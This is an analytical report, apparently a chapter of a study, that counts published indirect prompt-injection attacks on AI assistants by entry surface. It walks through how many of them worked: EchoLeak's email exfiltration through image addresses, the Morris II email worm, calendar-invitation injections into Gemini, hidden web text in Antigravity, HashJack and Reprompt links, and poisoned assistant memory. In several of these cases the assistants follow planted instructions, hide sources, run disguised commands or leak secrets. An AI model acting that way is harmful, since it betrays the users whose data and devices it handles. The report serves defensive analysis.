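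However, widening only one category skews the comparison, because others can be widened too. Links and images can be counted with web pages, and skills and tool descriptions can be counted with repository content.

| Group | Table's wording | After checking ten rows | Without Rehberger's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar, documents, chat and business records | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Web pages, links and user-supplied images | 11 | 10 | 5 |
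| Repository content, tool descriptions and skills | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Direct prompts | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Across two groups, or no surface named | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **36** | **36** | **24** |

After the check, the three groups tie at ten attacks each. The tie is a coincidence, and it depends on counting the GPT-4V image as web content, even though nobody knows how an outsider's image would have reached the user. One of the two attacks left over is CurXecute, which targeted Cursor. The table lists a Slack or GitHub message for it, so it fits equally well under workplace and repository content.

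By changing how surfaces are grouped, a compiler could therefore use this list to support almost any claim about which surface is most common. The web looks dominant if web pages count as one category and office content is split into five. Merging the office content and leaving the other categories unchanged makes workplace assistants look like the main target. Readers of a published count should check how it groups surfaces before they look at the ranking.

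### Removing one researcher's attacks

Rehberger is the author of 12 of the 36 attacks, according to the paper's reference list. No other researcher or company has more than three. The test that excludes his rows shows how much the ranking reflects his interests.

Excluding Rehberger's 12 attacks lowers the count for web pages from seven to two, for repository content from eight to three, and for email from three to two. The check changed the category of four attacks, all of them his, so the counts for the remaining 24 are the same with or without the corrections. Whether web pages or repositories come first in the full set depends almost entirely on how Rehberger's attacks are coded.

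Removing his 12 attacks changes the groups even more. Only one of them used workplace content, while five used web content, five used repository content and one was a direct prompt. Without them, workplace content leads with nine attacks, against five for each of the other groups. The security company PromptArmor has three attacks in the table, including those on Slack and Notion AI. Without those three as well, workplace content still leads with seven, against five for web content and four for repository content.

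Rehberger's choice of products explains much of this. He mostly tested coding agents and assistants that browse, which routinely read code and web pages. Practical matters also affected what he could test. Access to Devin cost him $500 for 30 days, and he published three posts on it. He sometimes chose an attack's surface for convenience too, as with the source code file he used for Copilot.

This test doesn't show that the table would be more accurate without Rehberger's 12 attacks. They worked on real products, and other people would have found some of them anyway. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security also reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft, and Ari Marzuk seems to have found it independently, so it would have become public without Rehberger, though perhaps with a different surface in the demonstration. Removing all 12 attacks therefore overstates his effect on the record, but if they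 stay in, a third of the count reflects his choice of products.

### Findings that hold under every version

The most robust finding is that the attacks entered through many kinds of surface. Excluding direct prompts, they used 11 kinds, and all 11 remain without Rehberger's attacks. His indirect attacks used only three of them (web pages, repository content and email). Removing PromptArmor's three attacks as well eliminates skills, because only its attack on Claude Cowork used one. Chat messages and shared documents then appear only in rows that name several surfaces. No surface or group of surfaces accounts for half of the indirect attacks in any of these counts. The highest share is 43%, for workplace content when Rehberger's attacks are excluded.

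None of the attacks entered through an assistant's memory, although at least four saved instructions there. This is partly a matter of definition, since text in memory got there by some other route. An attacker could still have written to the memory directly, for example by breaking into the victim's account, but none of these attacks did.

The most common surface depends on how the attacks are counted. Web pages lead in some versions and repository content in others, and workplace content can lead both. Web pages and email tie when Rehberger's attacks are left out, so the count doesn't reliably show that web pages are a more common way in. Repository content stays ahead of email in all six versions of the count by surface, but twice by only one attack. Email overtakes it if a compiler counts every surface mentioned and also leaves out Rehberger's attacks.

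### Why a confidence interval would mislead

A confidence interval would not show how much these shares depend on individual researchers. Web pages account for 7 of 32 indirect attacks, and the usual 95% interval for that share (by Wilson's method) runs from 11% to 39%. This is how much the share would vary if someone repeatedly drew 32 attacks at random from the same large pool. Leaving out one researcher's attacks gives 2 of 21, or just under 10%, which is below the interval.

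The calculation fails because Brodt and colleagues chose these attacks rather than drawing them at random. Their selection from the August 2025 series listed by Embrace the Red shows how such choices can affect the count. *The Summer of Johann*, on Simon Willison's Weblog, lists posts on Devin for 6, 7 and 8 August. The table includes the first and third but omits the second, on how Devin can leak secrets. It also omits a 5 August attack on the coding agent Amp, which altered the agent's own settings much as the Copilot attack did.

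The attacks aren't independent either. A researcher who finds that a method works on one product will often try it on the next, so 12 attacks by one person contain less information about the whole field than 12 by different people. A confidence interval doesn't account for this, and it would shrink if the compiler added the rest of the August series. The spread between the versions, from 2 to about 10 attacks for web pages and from 3 to 8 for repository content, is a better measure of the uncertainty.

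## Email, calendar invitations, shared documents and business records

Ten of the 36 attacks listed by Brodt and colleagues entered through workplace content. Assistants search this material to answer questions, and outsiders write some of it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot can draw on the user's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone who has an employee's email address can send text to that mailbox.

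### From an arriving message to the model's input

A mailbox is usually too large for a model's input, so the assistant fetches a few relevant items for each question. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which works like this:

1. A message arrives and the software stores it, often in several pieces.
2. An embedding model converts each piece into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors.
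3. The user asks a question, and the embedding model converts that too.
4. The software scores every stored piece against the question and picks the K highest scorers, where K is a small number such as five.
5. The software adds these pieces to the model's input along with the question, and the model answers or calls a tool.

The usual score is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

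Here q is the question's vector and d is the vector of a stored piece of text. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the two vectors point in similar directions. The score doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so a stranger's email can score as well as an internal report, and both then go into the model's input together.

Planted text must still rank among the top K results to reach the model, and many tests skip this step. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which the user asks about the "latest email" and the latest email is the malicious one. In the paper's own tests on 11 standard document collections, ordinary planted text was never retrieved for natural questions. Adding a short string of tokens, tuned to a question the attacker had to guess in advance, brought the text into the top results almost every time. The tuning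 cost as little as $0.21 per question. In a test workflow with several agents, one such email made GPT-4o leak SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers) in about 80% of trials.

Some requests make an agent read a malicious item without first ranking it against others for relevance. An assistant asked for the week's meetings fetches all of them, and a sales agent told to process a new enquiry reads it whatever its subject.

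### EchoLeak

Aim Security found EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

The attacker sent one email, which could come from any address and needed no attachment. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection in incoming content because the instructions appeared to be for the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot.

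Aim's researchers didn't know how Copilot's retrieval worked. Ravia, who leads the research team, reasoned that a short email on one subject would match only a few questions. So they wrote a long email covering several subjects that employees often ask about, such as leave and onboarding, and repeated the instructions under each. If the software split the email into pieces, each piece could match a question separately. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

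Once Copilot retrieved the email, the email made it pick out the most sensitive information in its input and put it in the address of an image. That input could include the conversation, files and messages Copilot had fetched, and background details such as the user's name. The attack could leak only information in the input, not the whole mailbox, and the input depended largely on the user's question.

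The attack got past two defences meant to stop data from leaving. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing a link. The user's browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other web pages on request. The browser requested the image through this service, which forwarded the request, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint as the relay, but the victim had to accept an invitation first. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't cite it as a source.

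EchoLeak was "zero-click" in that the victim didn't have to open the email or click anything, but they did have to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. Ravia calls EchoLeak the first attack of this kind on a major AI application. The Bing Chat image request of 2023 also needed no click, but the user had to have the assistant read a page containing the attacker's text. With EchoLeak, the attacker could choose the victim and send the text uninvited. Reddy and Gujral go further, describing earlier prompt injection attacks as largely theoretical, but this overlooks a working email attack on Copilot in 2024.

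Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and it found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the link format used in the attack from outside content, and Microsoft has reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some answers. Reddy and Gujral worked from public accounts and didn't test the fix. They also suggest that Copilot never use email from unknown external senders to answer questions about internal projects. This would have stopped EchoLeak at its entry point, email, but Copilot would also ignore some useful mail.

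Sources give different dates for EchoLeak. Ravia's page is dated 31 May 2025, while Reddy and Gujral put public disclosure at 11 June. Willison (2025) also linked to the write-up on 11 June, so June is the better month to use in a count.

### The email attacks of 2024

The email attack on Copilot that Embrace The Red disclosed in August 2024 could reach more of the mailbox than EchoLeak. The planted instructions made Copilot search for additional messages, so it could collect information the user hadn't asked about. In one demonstration it found login codes for Slack. Microsoft had already blocked the automatic image loading used to extract data from Bing Chat, so the attack hid the stolen text as invisible characters in a link that the user had to click. A year later, EchoLeak again extracted data automatically.

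*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) added a way for an injection to spread from one email assistant to the next. Its worm, Morris II, named after the Morris worm of 1988, was an email with instructions to copy its whole text into any reply. The recipient's assistant stored the email, retrieved it later while drafting a message, and included the instructions and some of the user's private information in the draft. The next recipient's assistant then stored that message. After the first step, the text arrives from a colleague or acquaintance, so distrusting email from strangers would not stop it.

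The researchers tested this on their own email assistant, using real messages from Enron, the collapsed energy company. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the size of the set as 2,000 messages from 20 employees. About one in five of the emails the assistant generated infected a new assistant. A detector that looked for unusual similarity between the model's input and output caught every worm in the main test, with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless messages. The team avoided live products so as not to release a worm. Morris II therefore shows that such a worm can work, but it wouldn't qualify for the count under the rules in step 2.

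### Calendar invitations and notifications

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that instructions in the title of a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant operate physical devices. They sent the invitation to an account they owned. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read the title along with the real appointments. Across 14 scenarios, the assistant's actions included deleting an event, turning on a boiler, opening a window and starting a video call that showed the user to the attacker.

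Google had designed Gemini so that the part that reads the calendar could not directly start the part that controls the home. The planted text got around this because it stayed in the conversation until the user said something like "thanks", and Gemini then carried out the instruction in its next reply. A user who checked only what happened immediately after Gemini read the calendar would have seen nothing wrong.

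A calendar's settings determine whether an outsider can write to it. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the invitation by email. The researchers think most people keep the default. Limiting invitations to known senders would stop many strangers but not people the victim knows. The researchers' examples include a boss or spouse who wants to find out where the victim is, and a former friend who opens the victim's windows to get in and steal.

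SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, later found a similar opening in phone notifications. Gemini on Android reads incoming notifications for context, so instructions could arrive through WhatsApp, Signal, Slack, SMS or Instagram, according to AI Fire's *Hackers found a new way to trick Gemini through WhatsApp*. These count as chat messages, even though the assistant reads them in the notification rather than in the app. They also increase the number of possible attackers, because sending a text message requires only the victim's phone number.

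### Chat channels and documents

Getting a message into a company's chat system is harder than getting one into a mailbox. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack from August 2024 in which the attacker already had access to the victim's Slack workspace and posted a message in a public channel. Slack's AI assistant searched both public channels and the user's private ones. When the user asked about a secret key kept in a private channel, the assistant also retrieved the attacker's message and replied with a link that would send the key to the attacker if clicked.

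The attack is notable mainly because it let someone with permission to post in a public channel read data from a private channel they couldn't access. The victim didn't need to have joined the public channel. Willison (2024) notes that Slack AI also searched uploaded documents. If an employee uploads a file from outside, its author might get text into the search without a Slack account.

GeminiJack exploited a search index that combined shared documents, calendar invitations and email. The security company Noma found the flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, in June 2025 and reported it the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. An attacker could plant text by sharing a document or by sending a calendar invitation or an email. An employee's ordinary search, such as one for the company's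 budgets, then retrieved that text. According to SC Media, the text made Gemini run another search, such as one for the sales department's emails, and put the results in the address of an image. Because the same search covered all three surfaces, an administrator who blocked outside invitations would still have had to deal with shared documents and email.

The attack on Notion AI began with a document that the user uploaded. The user could have prevented the attack by declining to upload it, an opportunity they don't get when a search retrieves a shared file. But people routinely upload files they didn't write, such as CVs and invoices.

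### Public forms

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns submissions from a form on a company's website into records of potential customers, known as leads. In ForcedLeak, which Noma disclosed in September 2025, the attacker put instructions in the form's description field, which accepts about 42,000 characters and so leaves plenty of room for planted text. The instructions took effect when an employee later asked Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, to process the lead, and the agent could then leak other customer records (Apostol, 2025, *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*). Varonis attributes the agent's ability to send data out to a misconfigured content security policy, the list of outside addresses that a web page may contact.

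Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes two attacks, published by Capsule Security in April 2026, that also used forms. In PipeLeak, text in a public lead form made Agentforce send customer data out by email. In ShareLeak, text in a SharePoint form reached an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to make their own agents. The agent emailed customer data to the attacker, using actions its builder had connected. Neither attack needed a hidden image or an unusual link, because the agents could already send email.

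PipeLeak targeted the same Salesforce product as ForcedLeak about seven months later, also through a lead form. Whatever Salesforce had changed in between, an outsider could still use such a form to give the agent instructions.

ShareLeak is also hard to date. The CVE record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), appeared on 22 January 2026, almost three months before the April accounts of the attack, and its title doesn't mention prompt injection. The April date is better for counting disclosures, because a bare CVE entry doesn't document a working attack.

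### Who can write to each surface

| Surface | Who can put text there | When the assistant reads it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone with the user's address | A question matches the email, or the user asks about recent mail | EchoLeak |
| Business record | Anyone who can open the form | An employee or automated process handles the record | ForcedLeak, PipeLeak, ShareLeak |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone with the address, unless the settings restrict invitations | The user asks about upcoming events | *Invitation Is All You Need!* |
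| Shared document | Anyone able to share a file with the user | A search matches the document | GeminiJack |
| Chat message | A member of the workspace | A search covers the channel | Slack AI |
| Uploaded document | Someone whose file the user chooses to upload | The user uploads it | Notion AI |

Email and public forms are the easiest surfaces for an attacker to write to, but forms are more useful. An email aimed at Copilot must match a question the victim happens to ask, while a company normally wants its agent to read every enquiry submitted through a form. The attacker also doesn't need to know anyone's address to use a form.

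Forms are harder to defend than email because a sales agent that ignored everything outsiders wrote would have nothing to process. Copilot would be less useful if it couldn't read strangers' mail, but it could still answer many internal questions. The practical protection for a sales agent is to limit what it may do after reading an enquiry, for example by requiring an employee's approval before it sends customer data anywhere. Support tickets pose the same problem, including those that coding agents read.

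How easily an attacker can reach an assistant through documents depends on which files the assistant searches. Embrace The Red points out that an attacker may be able to share a file with someone who never asked for it. If the assistant searches such files automatically, a shared document is almost as open to outsiders as email. The attacker needs the user's cooperation if the assistant searches only files the user has opened or saved.

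### How vendors responded

Vendors sometimes disputed whether a finding was a flaw, or how serious it was. In January 2024 Rehberger told Microsoft that Copilot could produce invisible characters. Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. He replied that the characters would matter more as part of a longer attack, but received no answer. Microsoft opened a case in February, after he submitted the full attack chain and showed it stealing sales figures. The low rating was understandable for the original report, since invisible characters do little harm alone, but it didn't account for their use in a longer attack.

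PromptArmor demonstrated that a message in a public Slack channel could influence what Slack's AI assistant did with private data. Candid.Technology's *Slack AI vulnerable to prompt injection* reports that Slack considered it intended behaviour for the assistant to retrieve messages from public channels the user hadn't joined. That rule is reasonable for human readers, since any member can open those channels anyway, but it doesn't address the problem PromptArmor demonstrated. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published, and SC Media says the issue could have enabled phishing by an insider.

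Google accepted the calendar findings and gave the fixes high priority, but its statement called the techniques "theoretical". That description is fair if it means nobody had used them against real users, but the researchers had demonstrated all 14 scenarios on Google's live products and recorded them on video.

A vendor's fix may leave the entry surface open. In 2025 the security company Zenity attacked an agent it had built with Copilot Studio, and Microsoft issued a fix within two months. Zenity wrote, in an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, that the fix seemed mainly to block the text used in the attack. Willison argues that data theft becomes possible when a system combines private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Blocking the way out can therefore stop a theft even if the planted text still reaches the model. It would not have stopped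 the attack that made Gemini open a window, because that attack sent no data out. Google added more requests for user confirmation of such actions.

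## Web pages, links, images and stored memory

An attacker can send an email straight to the victim's mailbox, but text on a web page does nothing until the victim's assistant opens the page, so the attacker has to arrange that visit. A link can avoid this problem by carrying the instructions in its URL. Images and memory also appear in many write-ups, but usually with images as the carrier and memory as the store.

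### How a page becomes model input

An assistant may read a web page because the user asked for a summary, a search returned the page, or an agent followed a link during a task. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), a report on an attack on Microsoft's consumer Copilot, describes how Copilot summarizes a page. Copilot requests the page from its server and adds the full HTML, including any hidden text, to the model's input, and the model writes the summary from that.

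When an assistant searches the web, the attacker's page must be among the results it reads, much as a malicious email must be retrieved from a mailbox. Some agents work from screenshots as well as HTML. Screenshots leave out HTML comments, so an injection that relies on the screenshot must appear in the image, however faintly.

An attacker can get the assistant to read the injected text by sending the victim a link, writing a page on a subject the victim is likely to look up, or posting on a page that already has many readers.

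### Pages that the attacker owns

A page's owner controls all of its HTML and can hide text anywhere in it. Greshake and colleagues used hidden text against Bing Chat in 2023, and the 2024 attack on ChatGPT's search tool used it too.

In PromptArmor's November 2025 attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, the bait was a web page offering a guide to connecting software to an Oracle business system. The page also contained malicious instructions in type one pixel high. According to Willison, these instructions made the Gemini model in Antigravity collect cloud credentials and code from the developer's project and send them to an outside site through the tool's own browser.

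Two protections failed in that attack. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to the credentials file, so Gemini read it with a shell command. The browser could visit only approved sites, but the default list included a public service where anyone can record incoming requests. Google already listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue in Antigravity, so new reports of it earned no bug bounty, and a search of bounty records alone would miss attacks like this one.

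Some attacks use more than one page. In the 2025 attack that exposed Devin's files to the internet, the attacker split the instructions between two websites, according to Chang and colleagues. Text on the first site made Devin start a local web server for its files and then visit the second, where more text made it open the server to the public and reveal the address. A filter that checks each page separately may find neither suspicious enough to block. The attack still counts once, under web pages.

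Two disclosures from October 2024 concern Claude Computer Use, a feature that lets Anthropic's model operate a computer. Brodt and colleagues list an attack in which a web page made the agent run the attacker's code. Chang and colleagues describe one in which the instructions were in a PDF on the user's computer. Claude rejected a plainly destructive command but decoded and ran a disguised version. The two disclosures could be mistaken for one because they share a product and month, but the PDF attack belongs under documents. It is also a borderline injection, since the user had asked Claude to follow the file's instructions, though presumably not to damage the computer.

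A prompt injection can succeed when an AI browser simply visits a page. In October 2025 the security team at Brave, which makes a web browser, told an AI browser called Fellou to go to a page they had prepared, without asking for a summary or any other task. Willison reports that Fellou read the page, opened Gmail and sent private data from it to an outside address. He couldn't tell from Brave's account whether Fellou's makers had fixed the flaw.

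### Comments on someone else's page

An attacker who posts a comment on a popular site can reach its existing visitors instead of having to attract them. The Bing Chat data theft of 2023 could start from a comment or an advertisement. In 2025, Brave warned that simply summarising a Reddit post in an AI browser could let an attacker steal the user's money or private data. Perplexity's Comet was one of the browsers Brave examined.

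An attacker who posts a comment on someone else's site gives up some control. The site decides what formatting is allowed, which can rule out hidden text, and moderators may delete the comment. The model also processes the rest of the page, which can draw its attention away from the comment.

A rule that stops a company's agents from opening unknown websites would block a page that an attacker set up last week, but it would allow an attacker's comment on a well-known forum. Both count as web pages here. A column for whether the attacker owned the page would make the count more useful for choosing defences.

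The Bing Chat attack also had a lasting effect on other products. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a write-up of a 2026 conference talk, reports that Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and fix data theft through automatically loaded images. Fixes for Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and many other products followed. These fixes all limited how data could leave the assistants, which still read strangers' web pages because that is much of what people use them for.

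### The Claude for Chrome finding of July 2026

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model act in the user's browser. In July 2026 Manifold Security showed that another extension could start tasks in it by faking a mouse click. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the current version of Claude for Chrome and confirmed the flaw. The other extension could start only nine tasks, all with prompts written by Anthropic. Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

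Manifold classed this as indirect prompt injection, but it doesn't fit the definition used here. The attacker forged the user's consent but planted no text, and the model followed a prompt written by its own developer. The finding should therefore stay out of the count. It certainly doesn't belong in the web page column, because the attack started from software the victim had installed.

Two earlier flaws in the same extension are closer to prompt injection. ClaudeBleed, which the security company LayerX found in April 2026, let another extension give Claude any text. The other flaw, which Anthropic patched earlier that year, let any website insert prompts. It would count under web pages, although the text arrived as a prompt rather than as part of a page Claude was reading.

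Accounts of the July flaw differ in ways that could mislead a coder. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI agent security*, a round-up of four attacks from that month, that any installed extension could quietly take over Claude for Chrome. According to The Hacker News, the extension needed permission to run scripts on Claude's website, and in the default mode the user still had to approve the task. Only users who had switched on "Act without asking" would have had no chance to refuse. Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode.

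### Links that carry the instructions

HashJack hides text after the # sign in a legitimate site's address. It works because some AI browsers pass the whole address to the assistant as information about the open page. The browser leaves the hidden text out of its request to the site, so the visit looks ordinary to the site's owner and to a company's network filter.

The user has to open the link and then ask the assistant something. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025) tested this on five products. It worked on Comet, Microsoft's Copilot for Edge and Google's Gemini for Chrome, but failed on Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas. The affected assistants showed false financial news, the wrong dose for a medicine or a link to a fake login page while the user was on a site they trusted. Only Comet sent the user's data to the attacker unprompted, because the other two could not act on their own. In Edge,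 the user had to confirm before a link opened, and Chrome often turned the links into Google searches.

The vendors disagreed about whether this was a flaw. Microsoft reported a fix in October 2025. Perplexity's bug bounty service closed the report as having no security impact, then reopened it and eventually rated it critical. The final fix came in November. Google classified the behaviour as intended and had not changed it when Simonovich published on 25 November. Whether a count based on vendors' own advisories included this exploit would have depended on which company's product the researcher wrote up.

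Reprompt, published in January 2026, also needed one click, but the link filled in the user's prompt and Copilot ran it at once. Varonis found that Copilot's data-leak safeguard covered only the first web request, so a repeated request got through. The attacker's server then sent further instructions, and the data theft continued even after the user closed the chat. As with ZombAI, these later instructions don't change how the case is coded. The flaw affected the consumer version of Copilot but not business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

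### The case for calling Reprompt a direct prompt

Some coders would reasonably class Reprompt as direct prompt injection, because the software presents the attacker's text to the model as the user's request. A defence that teaches models to distrust outside content would therefore not stop it. HashJack, by contrast, works only if the model treats information about a page as an instruction. Varonis itself defines direct injection as the attacker controlling the input field, which is roughly what a pre-filled link achieves, and Chang and colleagues exclude direct user instructions from their taxonomy of indirect attacks.

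The counterargument is that Reprompt counts as a link attack under the third-party rule from step 2, because the assistant that acts on the attacker's text belongs to someone else and uses the victim's login and data.

According to Varonis's later account of CoSnitch, a pre-filled Copilot link only puts the text in the box, and the user must press Enter to submit it unless the link also contains a second, undocumented setting. Pressing Enter brings the case closer to a direct prompt, because the user submits the text personally and has had a chance to read it first. The researchers learned about the second setting from Copilot's answers, which named it while explaining why such an attack could not work.

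Among the 36 attacks, the choice moves one row. Counting Reprompt as direct would leave HashJack as the only link and reduce the indirect attacks from 32 to 31. The effect grows when the count extends further into 2026, because Varonis published three more attacks that begin with a click on a link:

| Attack | Published | Product | Why the link looked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HashJack | November 2025 | Comet, Copilot for Edge, Gemini for Chrome | It led to a genuine website |
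| Reprompt | January 2026 | Consumer Copilot | It led to Microsoft's own site |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | It led to Microsoft's own site |
| RovoBlast | August 2026 | Atlassian's Rovo | It led to Atlassian's own site |
| CoSnitch | August 2026 | Consumer Copilot | It led to Microsoft's own site |

Adding the three would raise the number of link attacks from two to five, four of them from Varonis, which had found a productive technique. A coder who treats the Varonis attacks as direct prompts would count one link attack either way. The trend in links therefore depends on a single team as much as the count of repository attacks depends on Rehberger.

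The newer attacks show that the problem moved into workplace products. SearchLeak combined the link with two conventional web flaws to take emails, calendar entries and files, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Rovo can search Jira, Confluence, Slack and more than 50 other connected services. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes how stolen data left through Rovo's built-in research agent, which browses the web on its own.

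Vendors can fix a link flaw more completely than an injection in content, because an assistant can stop running prompts from links without losing much but would be of little use if it ignored files. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Atlassian fixed RovoBlast on its own servers on 8 July 2026. PromptArmor had shown a separate attack on Rovo that used a file. Customers had no patch to install for that attack and could only restrict which people and apps used the assistant.

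CoSnitch had Copilot build a web address containing the stolen data and then fetch it. A general limit on which addresses a model can fetch could also have blocked this. Willison explains that Anthropic's web-fetch tool for developers lets Claude fetch only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier results contained, so Claude cannot add a password to a new address and fetch it.

### Images as carriers

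A multimodal model accepts pictures as well as text. In a common design, a vision encoder turns small patches of the picture into vectors that join the text tokens in the model's input. Models learn during training to read text in pictures, so a sentence in a photograph can influence the answer much as a typed one can. The encoder may also detect lettering too faint for a person to notice.

The GPT-4V demonstration of October 2023 showed that hidden text in an image could redirect a commercial model. It is now mainly of historical interest, and it did not address how a stranger's image would have reached the user.

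Brave's October 2025 attack on Comet did not require the attacker to send anyone an image, because the user's own screenshot turned a web page into one. Comet users can ask about a screenshot of the page they are viewing. Brave prepared a page with almost invisible text over a picture, took a screenshot and asked Comet who the author was. Willison reports that Comet followed the hidden instructions, which told it to look up the user's email address in their Perplexity account and send it to an outside site. The web page was therefore the entry surface, and the image only carried the instructions to Comet.

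Images are rare among the best-documented attacks. Of the 36 attacks in the main count, only the GPT-4V attack used an image as its surface. Chang and colleagues chose six real cases to cover as many kinds of injection as possible, and none used an image. Their taxonomy has no category for the medium of the planted text, though they suggest adding one for multimodal systems.

The Bing Chat theft, EchoLeak and ForcedLeak used images to send data out, and the model did not read text from a picture in any of them. Searching write-ups for the word "image" would therefore make images seem a much more common source of injected instructions than they were.

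### How planted text gets into memory

A model usually saves text to memory by calling a tool, as it would to send an email, so planted text that can make it use its tools can also make it write to memory. In agents such as OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs continuously, the memory is a set of plain text files that the agent edits.

The attacks on ChatGPT's memory came through a website (SpAIware), a GitHub issue (ZombAI), and an email and a shared file (ZombieAgent). Each time, ChatGPT itself saved the attacker's instructions, and the attacker had no prior access to the memory.

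In the Microsoft 365 Copilot case, the document about Albert Einstein led Copilot to save an instruction to its memory. According to Embrace The Red, when the user later mentioned a password or code in a new conversation, Copilot displayed a small preview page that loaded a font from the attacker's server, and the font request contained the secret. The only sign when the instruction was saved was a line in small type saying that Copilot had updated its memory. Microsoft reported the memory flaw fixed in December 2025 and the preview flaw in March 2026.

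The same write-up documents other attacks that need separate entries. In one, which did not use memory, a shared Word document made Copilot find and leak an email after the user typed only a greeting. In another, a file made the consumer Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser send the user's saved memories to an outside server. The attacker stole the memories but did not use memory to deliver or store the injection.

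CoSnitch used a web page to plant an instruction in the consumer Copilot's memory. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Copilot gave a normal one but also saved the attacker's instruction. In one test, it later told the user that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. This attack is separate from the CoSnitch link attack, so the write-up should count as one entry under web pages and one under links.

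The dates suggest that blocking one route of attack helps little. On 6 December 2025, Microsoft reported a fix for memory changes through uploaded files in the consumer Copilot. Varonis reported the web page route that same month, and Microsoft shipped patches for CoSnitch on 18 August 2026.

### The poisoned-memory studies of July 2026

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a single email could plant a false memory in an AI agent. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, did not reveal this in its reply, and behaved differently in a later session because of it. The researchers trained a model to write the emails and tested its drafts on a local copy of a typical agent, so the attacker needed no contact with the victim's agent before sending one. The emails succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) on OpenClaw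 with GPT-5.4 and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6.

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, reports that it was difficult to make two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, overwrite their memory files with outside content. This appears to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results, but it is weak evidence that the memory files are safe, because it rests on a few simple attempts during early exploration. The main experiments began with the malicious text already in the files. Zhang and colleagues put far more effort into their emails and targeted agents that people expect to remember facts from their mail.

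Both studies treat memory as the place where the text ends up. In the work by Zhang and colleagues, the entry surface is email. Their attack would qualify for the count because OpenClaw is a real product. However, they also report success on two other agents, NanoClaw and Hermes, so under the rule of one entry per chain and product, this one paper could add several entries for email.

### When memory is the entry surface

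| Case | Where a model first read the text | Store |
|---|---|---|
| SpAIware (2024) | Web page | ChatGPT's memory |
| ZombAI (2024) | GitHub issue | ChatGPT's memory |
| ZombieAgent (2026) | Email or shared file | ChatGPT's memory |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2026) | Uploaded document | Copilot's memory |
| CoSnitch, summary attack (2026) | Web page | Consumer Copilot's memory |
| Email study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) | Email | The agent's memory files |
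| Cisco's attack on Claude Code | Memory files | Memory files |

The exception is Cisco's attack, which Gadgil and colleagues describe as a malicious software package that changed Claude Code's memory files and one of its settings, so that the attacker's text persisted across projects and restarts. Ordinary program code wrote the text, so a model first read it in memory. That makes memory the entry surface under the rule in step 4. Anthropic has since patched the flaw.

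Users can create the same situation themselves. People share instruction files for coding agents in public repositories, and someone who copies one into their project adopts every line in it. The text enters through the copied file, so a coder should look for the text's source before classifying the surface as memory. Memory is the right code only when an attacker writes to it without going through a model or persuading the user to install the text.

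### What a count by entry surface hides

At least four of the 36 attacks saved instructions to memory, but the tally has no row for memory. It counts these attacks under web pages, repository content and other surfaces, and doesn't distinguish them from attacks that ended with the conversation. A reader could easily conclude that memory needs no separate protection.

A control on memory would have interrupted attacks from several surfaces. Microsoft (2026) describes two such controls in Microsoft 365 Copilot: classifiers that remove suspected injections before anything is saved, and a check for discrepancies such as tool use that doesn't match the task. Rehberger recommends that an assistant suggest a memory rather than save it, unless the user clearly asked it to remember something. The user would then have seen the Einstein attack, but might still have approved the memory if it looked harmless.

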